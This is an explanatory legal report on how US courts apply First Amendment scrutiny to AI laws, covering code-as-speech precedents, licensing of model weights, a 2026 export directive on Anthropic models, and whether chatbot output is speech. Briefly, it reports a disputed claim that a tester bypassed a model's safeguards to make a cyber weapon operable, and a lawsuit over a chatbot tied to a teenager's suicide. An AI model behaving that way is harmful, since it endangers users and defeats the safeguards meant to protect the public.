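# First Amendment Review of AI Regulation in the United States

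## The levels of First Amendment review and how a court chooses one

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech." It binds Congress directly and the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, so it limits a California statute on AI as much as a federal one. Judges have always allowed some laws that affect speech. They have developed a few tests for such laws, some very hard for a government to pass and some very easy, and a court hearing a challenge first decides which test to apply. Lawyers call these tests levels, or tiers, of review or scrutiny.

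That first decision matters for AI because many AI laws and proposals come close to regulating speech. California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York has passed a similar law. Other proposals would require companies to get permission before releasing a model, or would forbid models from producing certain content. Judges will almost certainly uphold such a law if they see it as an ordinary safety rule, but will probably strike it down if they see it as control over what people say.

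### From speech or conduct to the right test

A court first asks whether the law regulates speech at all. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court described three ways a law can come under the First Amendment. It can regulate expression directly. It can regulate expressive conduct, such as burning a draft card at a protest. Or it can target something with no expressive element but still fall disproportionately on people engaged in speech. The Court acknowledged that it had never set out a clear framework for the third situation, and it assumed without deciding that the TikTok law fit there. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that precedent left no doubt that the law implicated the First Amendment.

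A law that meets none of these descriptions, or that restricts only unprotected speech, gets rational-basis review, the minimum for any legislation. The unprotected categories are few and long established. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) lists the main ones: obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to a crime.

If the law reaches protected speech, the court decides whether it is content-based. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2015 case about a town's rules for outdoor signs, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Courts also treat a neutrally worded law as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. For example, a noise limit in a park is content-neutral, a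 ban on political speeches there is content-based, and a ban on speeches against the mayor is both content-based and viewpoint-based. Courts are most suspicious of viewpoint-based laws because the government has taken a side.

Content-based laws normally get strict scrutiny, and content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny. Compelled speech usually gets strict scrutiny because an order to say something specific dictates the content of speech. Strict scrutiny is the default for such orders, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization.

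A government can avoid that default if the speech is commercial. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts also consider whether the speech promotes a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, and they disagree about how much speech beyond advertising counts as commercial. They review restrictions on commercial speech under the Central Hudson test, named for a 1980 case about an electric utility's advertising. They may review compelled commercial disclosures under the Zauderer test, which is easier for the government to meet and comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. Judges dispute whether Zauderer applies when the government is not correcting misleading advertising.

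| Test | Where courts use it | What the law needs | Who carries the burden | How laws usually fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, including most compelled speech outside commerce | A compelling interest, narrow tailoring, and no less restrictive way to serve the interest | Government | Nearly all fail |
| Intermediate scrutiny (O'Brien) | Content-neutral laws and incidental burdens on speech | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not substantially greater than necessary | Government, with deference to the legislature's predictions | Many survive |
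| Central Hudson | Commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | Government | Mixed |
| Zauderer | Compelled commercial disclosures | A purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Government | Most survive |
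| Rational basis | Laws that do not regulate speech, or restrict only unprotected speech | Any conceivable reasonable link to a legitimate aim | Challenger | Nearly all survive |

Strict and intermediate scrutiny differ most in how they treat less restrictive alternatives. Under strict scrutiny, a law fails if the government could have reached its goal while restricting less speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, such an alternative does not invalidate the law, as long as the government would achieve its goal less effectively without the law and the law does not burden substantially more speech than it needs to. The intermediate standard goes back to *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. The statute prohibited destroying a draft card for any reason, so its effect on protest was incidental.

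### What the choice of test settles, and what it leaves open

Litigation over a 2023 Texas law shows how the level of review can affect whether a law survives. The law requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The federal trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The U.S. Supreme Court, voting 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition*, rejected both tests, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

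Under that test, the filtering software no longer mattered. In 2004, the justices had found a federal law on online pornography likely unconstitutional because the government had not shown that filters would be less effective than the law. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes the 2025 test as less stringent than the earlier one.

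The majority's reasoning depended, though, on the kind of speech at issue, which was sexual material that is unprotected for children but protected for adults. The majority held that adults have no right to see such material without proving their age, which made the burden on them incidental. Justice Kagan, in dissent, answered that a law that defines speech by its content and burdens adults' access to it regulates that speech directly. The majority agreed with her that for *fully* protected speech, a burden gets the same scrutiny as a ban. So a state could not simply rely on this holding to require age checks for AI output that both children and adults have a right to read.

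The justices also disagreed about how hard strict scrutiny should be to pass. The majority wrote that the test works only if laws fail it in all but "truly extraordinary circumstances," and identified only one First Amendment case in which the Court had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and passed it. In 2015, the Court also upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally soliciting donations, but only four of the five justices in that majority thought strict scrutiny applied. Kagan called the test "highly rigorous but not fatal" and thought the Texas law might well pass it.

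The U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal statute that makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to settle disputes peacefully through international law and how to petition the United Nations. The government argued that the statute regulated only conduct and should get O'Brien review. The Court disagreed because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the group depended on what they said. They could pass on general knowledge, but training the group in a "specific skill" was a crime. The law was therefore content-based as applied to them, and the Court required a more demanding standard.

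The Court still upheld the law. Congress had found that these groups are so tainted by crime that any contribution helps their criminal activity, and a State Department affidavit supported that finding. The majority added that peaceful aid frees up a group's other resources, lends it legitimacy and strains American alliances. It deferred to Congress and the executive branch on these questions and did not require proof that teaching people to petition the UN had led to any attack. Justice Breyer objected to this reasoning in his dissent, which is excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. He argued that money given to a clinic can be diverted to buy a bomb, but that it is far from obvious how a lesson in petitioning could be diverted to violence. Cole (2013), counsel for the plaintiffs, writes that his side won unanimously on the standard of review, the main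 dispute in the briefs, but lost the case 6–3.

A government defending an AI law on security grounds can fairly cite *Holder* for its deference on facts, but the rest of the decision is harder to apply. The U.S. Supreme Court confined its holding to speech coordinated with designated foreign groups, and said that it was not approving limits on independent speech or on support for domestic organizations. In 2025 the Court called *Holder* an unusual application of strict scrutiny because of its deference on facts.

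In the *TikTok* litigation, the choice of test may not have changed the result. Congress had ordered the platform's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell it or lose the American market. A federal appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law. The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and also upheld it, without dissent. The Court relied on the government's interest in keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, which is unrelated to the content of videos on the platform. The company proposed alternatives such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, but the Court said Congress had latitude to choose. Justice Gorsuch had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral, but he voted to uphold it whatever the right tier of scrutiny. He worried that fights over tiers can obscure the real constitutional question.

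In that case, the majority did not decide whether the government's second argument, that China might secretly manipulate what users see, was content-based, because it found that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. It also warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry. A legislature that wants courts to treat a law aimed at an AI company the same way would have to build its own record.

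### How challenges reach a court

The form of a challenge also affects what a ruling means. A facial challenge attacks a law as a whole. In speech cases, it succeeds if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, so the challenger has to show the full range of people and situations the law covers. The website operators in *Free Speech Coalition* argued that the Texas law might force them to check ages even for their innocent pages. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that even if it did, they had not tried to show how many sites this would affect. The Court applied the same requirement in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case better known for its discussion of platforms' editorial choices.

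An as-applied challenge contests a law's use against one party. It is easier to prove than a facial challenge but settles less about the law. TikTok brought an as-applied challenge and pointed to the statute's exemption for product-review apps, which appeared content-based. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider the exemption because it belonged to a part of the statute that had not been used against TikTok.

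Most AI rulings so far concern preliminary injunctions. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party seeking one must show that it is likely to win, it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of hardships favors it, and the order would serve the public interest. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide the matter, because courts treat even a short loss of speech rights as irreparable harm. The burdens in the table also apply at this stage, so if strict scrutiny applies, the government must show that it is likely to satisfy that test.

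A court's decision on whether to block a law while a lawsuit proceeds is a prediction based on a limited record. In March 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, refused to block the state's training-data law at the request of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but left the law's constitutionality undecided. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he also cautioned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

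### An AI statute with four clauses

An imagined statute makes these distinctions easier to apply. Suppose that Congress requires the developers of powerful AI models to do four things:

1. Secure model weights against theft. (Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
2. Get a license before releasing the weights to the public.
3. Prevent the model from producing specified dangerous outputs, such as working instructions for a biological weapon.
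4. Publish a safety framework and a summary of the training data.

How a court reviews the license clause depends on whether publishing weights is speech. If it is, a license requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission to speak. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis that favors restricting dangerous models, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. They start from *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software.

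The clause on outputs applies to material based on its subject, as content-based laws do. But a court would first have to decide whether a model's output is protected speech, and whose speech it is. The publication clause compels speech, so the dispute there is whether that speech is commercial and, if so, whether Central Hudson or Zauderer governs. A court might treat the two documents differently, since a summary of training data is mostly a list of facts and a safety framework requires judgments about risk.

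The security clause is the easy case because it regulates conduct: how a company stores its files, who can open them and how it guards against intruders. The duty does not depend on what the model would write. Even a judge who thought that weights were speech would find little to object to, because the clause leaves a developer free to publish them. A developer might make the disproportionate-burden argument from *TikTok*, that it is a speaker and the cost of security falls on speakers like itself. That argument is weak here because access controls do not stop anyone from speaking.

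Laws that restrict no speech get rational-basis review, and so does the clause as long as it remains a security rule. The risk that thieves would run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards is reason enough for a court to uphold the clause. But if Congress defined "secure" so that a developer could comply only by never publishing its weights, the clause would restrict release and face the same question as the license.

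## Limits on releasing code and model weights

The argument that model weights are speech begins with lawsuits over encryption software in the 1990s. At the time, the federal government regulated encryption programs like weapons and required a license to send them abroad. Between 1999 and 2001, three federal appeals courts considered whether a computer program can be speech, and lawyers still rely mainly on those decisions when they argue about code.

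### The encryption and DVD cases

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. Export rules required him to ask the State Department for a license first. The department refused permission for both the paper and the code, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Bernstein sued, and the trial court held that the paper and the code were both speech and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

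In 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, by two votes to one. The majority gave two reasons for treating his source code as speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, unlike object code, the translated version that a computer runs. Cryptographers also used source code to state hypotheses precisely and check each other's results. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, but the majority answered that expressive code does not lose protection just because it also performs a function.

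The licensing requirement failed because it gave officials too much discretion. They could refuse a license on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, they had no firm deadline, and no court could review their final decision. A scientist could therefore wait indefinitely for permission to publish. The panel held that this was a prior restraint without the safeguards the Constitution requires. It did not decide whether a better-designed licensing requirement could be valid.

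The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never happened because the case became moot, as Judge Krause notes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a decision about gun files. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding on any court, even in the Ninth Circuit, though judges can still find its reasoning persuasive.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code that showed how computers work. The Sixth Circuit went further than the *Bernstein* panel and held that the First Amendment protects source code generally. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But it also said that the function of code is relevant when a court reviews a regulation, and it sent the case back for the trial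 court to apply intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows what that standard can allow. Eric Corley had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and film studios sued him under a federal ban on distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, that communication with a program's user sometimes is, and that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. Corley still lost, because the ban passed intermediate scrutiny. It applied to his program because the program could make a computer decrypt a disc, a capability the court held was not speech.

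After *Corley*, a government can defend a limit on code without denying that the code is speech, as long as the limit concerns what the code does. Courts have often accepted this defense. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 ruling in which a judge in Arizona upheld an engineer's indictment for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions.

### The gun-file cases

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. Its first lawsuit, against the State Department over export controls, settled before any court resolved the First Amendment question, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's license or registration. The company sued, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers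 New Jersey, ruled unanimously against it.

Krause, writing for the court, agreed that code can be speech but held that judges cannot assume that it is. A person claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates, if anything. Purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. She thought functional code was more like an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a technical product even though it contains information.

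The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company's complaint did not explain what most of its files were or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore did not need to decide whether New Jersey's law was content-based or a prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection for their code. The ruling does help them more than having no Third Circuit precedent, but following *Junger* would have helped them much more.

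Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates, without requiring further evidence that the code is expressive. New Jersey initially declined to respond. The justices asked the state for a response in September, and it filed one on November 25 (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). By early December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

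### From source code to weights

None of these cases involved model weights, and scholars disagree about how far the precedents extend to them.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks *Bernstein*'s reasoning counts against protecting weights. Cryptographers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but people share weights mainly so that computers can use them. A typical model has billions of weights, and even a skilled engineer can learn almost nothing from the numbers without running the model or analyzing it with other software.

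Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because researchers learn from them by probing and modifying models. He uses an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, everything would be speech, since every object conveys information about itself.

Rozenshtein's argument is weaker where it depends on weights being unreadable. He writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but in *Corley* the Second Circuit was willing to protect object code that one programmer shared with another. A research group could claim the same protection for weights it publishes for other researchers to study. Rozenshtein accepts some exceptions. If a person published weights to protest AI regulation, for example, the First Amendment would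 apply, although the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, considers only models trained on language, and he sees their weights as data that represent a huge collection of speech. People choose that collection, and their choices affect what the model conveys. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would differ greatly from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's speech as expression, even when a company does it with algorithms. Paradis thinks it does not matter that people cannot read the weights directly, because they cannot read the data in a digital photograph either.

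Paradis's argument is weaker for the finished weights than for the editing of the training data. The platforms in *Moody* showed users other people's posts, whereas weights do not present the training texts to anyone. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their data far more than ordinary compression does, and that they generally do not convey distinct ideas as a sentence does. Even if a judge accepted that weights are speech, strict scrutiny would not necessarily follow. A law that restricts a model because it can help someone build a weapon has more in common with the DVD law in *Corley* than with a law about which transcripts a developer may use.

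Paradis would give a model's algorithms less protection than its weights, because algorithms are instructions. Mark and Scher would give algorithms more protection, because training algorithms are much like Bernstein's source code. People write them in readable programming languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, while an automated process produces weights, which instruct a machine. Under Mark and Scher's approach, a legislature could restrict the release of a dangerous model's weights while leaving researchers free to publish their methods.

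Mark and Scher, however, rely on the mistaken premise that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code. As Krause points out, the panel expressed no opinion on the question because it had no evidence about how people used object code to communicate. Protecting algorithms also would not put them beyond regulation, since *Junger* and *Corley* both allow regulation of what code does if it survives intermediate scrutiny.

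Rozenshtein's argument is the more persuasive one when a company releases weights mainly so that people can run the model. Even if the company said that the release also advances science, under the Third Circuit's test it would need evidence that it was communicating ideas through the weights themselves. A laboratory that publishes weights as part of a study would have a stronger claim.

### Safety rules and licenses

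California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, could have tested these arguments, but the governor vetoed it. The version that the state senate passed required developers either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons that could cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against misuse. A developer probably could not maintain such precautions after publishing its weights, so the bill would have prevented some open releases. Critics argued that this censored code, and they also objected to the bill's effect on what models could write.

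Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein replied in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that the bill restricted weights because of what a model could do, and that courts had repeatedly upheld such limits, even on source code. They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They also described versions of the bill that might fail, such as one in which officials rejected every safety certificate unread or deliberately set standards no developer could meet.

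A license also raises the problem of prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publication from a licensing system with clear rules. Bans are harder to justify. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." In 1979, however, a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher think that a rule classifying AI research as secret would face this demanding standard.

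They expect a licensing requirement for releasing models to be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if the law sets clear criteria, requires a quick decision, allows an appeal to a court and makes the government justify any refusal. They add that a content-neutral system would not need these safeguards, citing *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for events in parks. That claim may be too broad, because the Supreme Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let courts review their decisions.

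### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

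Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. On June 26, the government allowed a small group of vetted users to return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access to both models resumed on July 1.

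There is no report of a First Amendment claim against the directive. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing over the controls. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23, but the summary in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists only claims that the government had exceeded its powers under federal statutes. One of Legion's arguments relied on a limit in the emergency-powers statute that protects "informational materials." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links that limit to First Amendment values. Legion dropped the suit after access resumed, so no court ruled on these arguments.

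Anthropic has made a First Amendment claim over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It argues that the Pentagon retaliated against it for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That claim does not depend on whether code is speech.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, connects the directive to the encryption cases, which it says established code as protected speech. It argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. In its view, people need good tools to express themselves and share knowledge, and an official who can cut off a tool without clear standards can abuse that power. EFF also notes that the government left other models with similar hacking abilities under a voluntary system.

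This argument is harder to make for Anthropic, which was selling access to a service, than for Bernstein and Junger, who wanted to publish code. As Harvard Law Review explains, a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The *Bernstein* panel's reasons for calling source code speech do not apply there. EFF's objection to unchecked power is stronger, since the directive had no published criteria. But the First Amendment rule against unchecked licensing protects expression, so a challenger would first have to show that the directive burdened users' own speech or their right to receive information.

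A court might never reach that question, because judges usually avoid constitutional issues when a statute can settle the case. According to the Harvard Law Review, using a hosted model probably does not count as an "export" under the Commerce Department's rules.

### The license clause in the example statute

The imagined statute requires a license before a developer releases a model's weights to the public. If a court decides that posting weights for anyone to run is not speech, the license requirement gets rational-basis review and almost certainly survives. If the court decides that it is speech, the result depends on why officials can refuse a license. If they refuse because tests show that the model can help make a biological weapon, intermediate scrutiny would probably apply, since the refusal concerns what the model does. The government could add that penalties after release are a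 poor substitute for licensing because nobody can recall the weights. A refusal because officials dislike the political views in the model's output would almost certainly fail.

As written, though, the clause has a defect like the one in *Bernstein* because it gives no grounds for refusal, no deadline and no right of appeal. It also covers every powerful model, while SB 1047 would have let developers release a model if they could certify that it was reasonably safe. The clause would be more likely to survive First Amendment review if Congress added the missing safeguards and limited refusals to specific, tested dangers.

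The clause does not cover a hosted model, because the weights stay on the company's servers. To regulate hosted models, Congress would also need to require a license for offering access. A developer would then get little help from the encryption cases, but its users might have a better claim than they would against limits on open weights. Rozenshtein argues that restricting weights does not stop most people from using AI, since they use hosted services. A license requirement for hosted access could stop them from using it. Rozenshtein also compares a model to a video game, which the government cannot simply ban even if the game's object code is not speech.

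If a court accepted the users' claim and applied intermediate scrutiny, the government would need evidence of a real danger. The two sides disagreed in June about whether the danger was real. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

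## Limits on what AI systems may produce

A legislature can also restrict what a model produces without restricting the model's release. A company that challenges such a law has to say whose speech the law restricts, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether an AI system's output is anyone's speech and, if so, whose.

The developer, the user and the reader could each claim First Amendment protection for a model's output. The developer chose the training data and shaped the model's behavior, and the user wrote the prompt. The reader may have a right to receive the text regardless of who produced it. The user and the reader are often the same person, but their claims differ. Someone who has a model draw a cartoon of the governor and then posts it is speaking, while someone who asks the model what the governor's tax plan would cost is mostly reading.

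### What *Moody* decided about editorial choices

Developers rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove, demote or label posts. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged both laws on their face. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at the best-known feeds and had not examined what else the laws might cover, such as direct messages.

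Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan also advised those courts that a platform makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when it compiles other people's posts into a feed under its own content rules. A state may not override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers. The platform keeps this protection even if it uses algorithms to apply its rules and leaves most posts up.

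The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, without applying any content standards of the platform's own. Justice Barrett, who joined the opinion, wrote in a concurrence that she doubted a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts those are. Justice Alito, writing for three justices, raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose own programmers cannot explain their decisions.

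*Moody* helps a developer most when the developer has made a rule about content, such as a rule that its model should not take sides on abortion, and less when the model produces sentences that nobody at the company foresaw. NetChoice reads the decision much more broadly and argues that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgments. The Court did not consider AI development, and the feeds it discussed followed written content standards.

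### Arguments over whether anyone is speaking

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues for broad First Amendment protection for AI output. He relies on developers' editorial control but thinks the reader's right is the stronger ground. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of an American who wanted to read a magazine from China. Barthold concludes that the text's effect on the reader matters, rather than its origin.

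He also argues that a state cannot get around readers' rights by regulating the developer. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court struck it down because booksellers who feared liability would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read.

These precedents do not directly address text written by AI, since people wrote the magazine and the books. Peter Salib, one of the law professors who defended SB 1047, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answers are nobody's speech. He reasons that the model has no constitutional rights, and that the developer is not communicating through the model, because it can produce text on almost any subject from almost any side and the developer does not know what that text will be. He also argues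 that the user who asks a question is not the author of the answer, and that a right to listen normally depends on someone else's right to speak.

*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a language model has no intention to communicate, because it produces text by repeatedly predicting and adding the fragment likely to come next. The paper concludes that there is no speaker, no speech and therefore little or nothing that a user has a right to receive. It adds that no binding American precedent protects speech made without significant, intentional human involvement, and cites as an example a 1983 case in which an appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of a talking cat.

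Atkinson and colleagues accept that an output may be speech if the developer directed the model to produce that particular output, though they say a minor filter is not enough. This exception to their argument may be broader than they intend. Large developers now write long documents about how their models should handle politics, medicine and other subjects, and train the models to follow them. Such training shapes outputs more than a minor filter does, but it does not dictate the exact words.

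The argument from intention is also weak against users. A person who asks for a satirical picture, rejects four versions and posts the fifth has plainly intended something, and the software is closer to a camera than to an independent speaker. In such cases, the user's claim is the strongest of the three. Someone who only reads an answer can rely on the reader's claim, which is plausible but untested.

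Judges have a practical reason to hesitate before calling AI outputs unprotected. Barthold warns that a government could then dictate what chatbots tell people about history or politics. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a city could not discriminate by viewpoint even among insults that the First Amendment does not protect. It is unclear whether that rule would apply to text that is not speech at all.

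### What the judge left open in *Garcia*

One of the first judges to consider these arguments did not resolve them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss her claims on First Amendment grounds.

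In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) qualify. She also allowed product-liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

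Conway did not hold that AI output is unprotected, and she could have reached a different conclusion on a fuller record. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may follow it, but it does not bind them.

### Advice from chatbots

Some states restrict chatbots that act as professionals. Illinois, for example, banned offering AI therapy without a licensed professional in 2025. A state might defend such a law as a rule about professional conduct, but *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes that defense harder.

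Colorado prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in the state who uses only conversation, challenged the ban. A federal appeals court treated it as a regulation of professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. The Supreme Court reversed, 8–1. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech by viewpoint, because counselors could support a young client's identity but not help the client try to change it. The Court sent the case back for more demanding review.

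After *Chiles*, a state cannot avoid First Amendment review of AI advice just by calling the advice treatment. But the decision leaves other questions open. Nobody disputed that Chiles, as a person, had speech rights, whereas a chatbot company would first have to show that somebody's speech is at stake. A law that bars chatbots from providing any therapy is also viewpoint-neutral, and Justice Kagan wrote separately that such a law would raise a different and harder question.

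Barthold argues that sweeping bans on expert advice from AI are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. A law that stopped companies from advertising a chatbot as a licensed therapist would be more likely to survive a challenge, since misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In spring 2026, Minnesota's legislature passed a ban on tools that "nudify" photographs, with only one vote against. A woman had testified that a friend of 20 years used AI to make pornographic images of her and more than 80 other women. The law bars companies from letting users create a realistic image that shows an intimate part of an identifiable person when the original picture did not. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation.

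Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photos, sued over Minnesota's "nudify" ban on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company called the law an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. The federal Justice Department supported xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake because users make the images. It also argues that xAI cannot speak for users who want nudified pictures, since the company forbids such pictures and has sued users over them. Citing *Corley* and the Third Circuit's gun-file ruling, the state describes Grok Imagine as a functional tool and concludes that intermediate scrutiny applies.

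The comparison with *Corley* is imperfect because the program in that case unlocked a disc, while Grok Imagine makes the picture itself. The Minnesota law also applies only if the picture shows certain parts of the body, which looks content-based under *Reed*. Minnesota answers that the law's purpose is to protect victims, whatever idea an image conveys. But the Supreme Court held in *Reed* that a law that is content-based on its face is subject to strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is good.

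Minnesota could still win under strict scrutiny. Much of what the law covers, such as sexual images of children, has no constitutional protection, and in 2020 the state's highest court upheld a law against spreading real intimate images without consent. The law's breadth is a harder problem, because its definition of nudifying does not mention consent and the state's criminal code counts the inner thigh as an intimate part. The law might therefore cover an adult who edits her own photo to see herself in a swimsuit. To win a facial challenge, xAI would have to show that such uses are substantial compared with the abuse.

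According to *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026), the law also imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable without knowing what a user did. The bookseller in *Smith* successfully challenged a law with a similar problem. Minnesota could argue that his case was different because he sold books that others had written, while xAI's own system makes the images.

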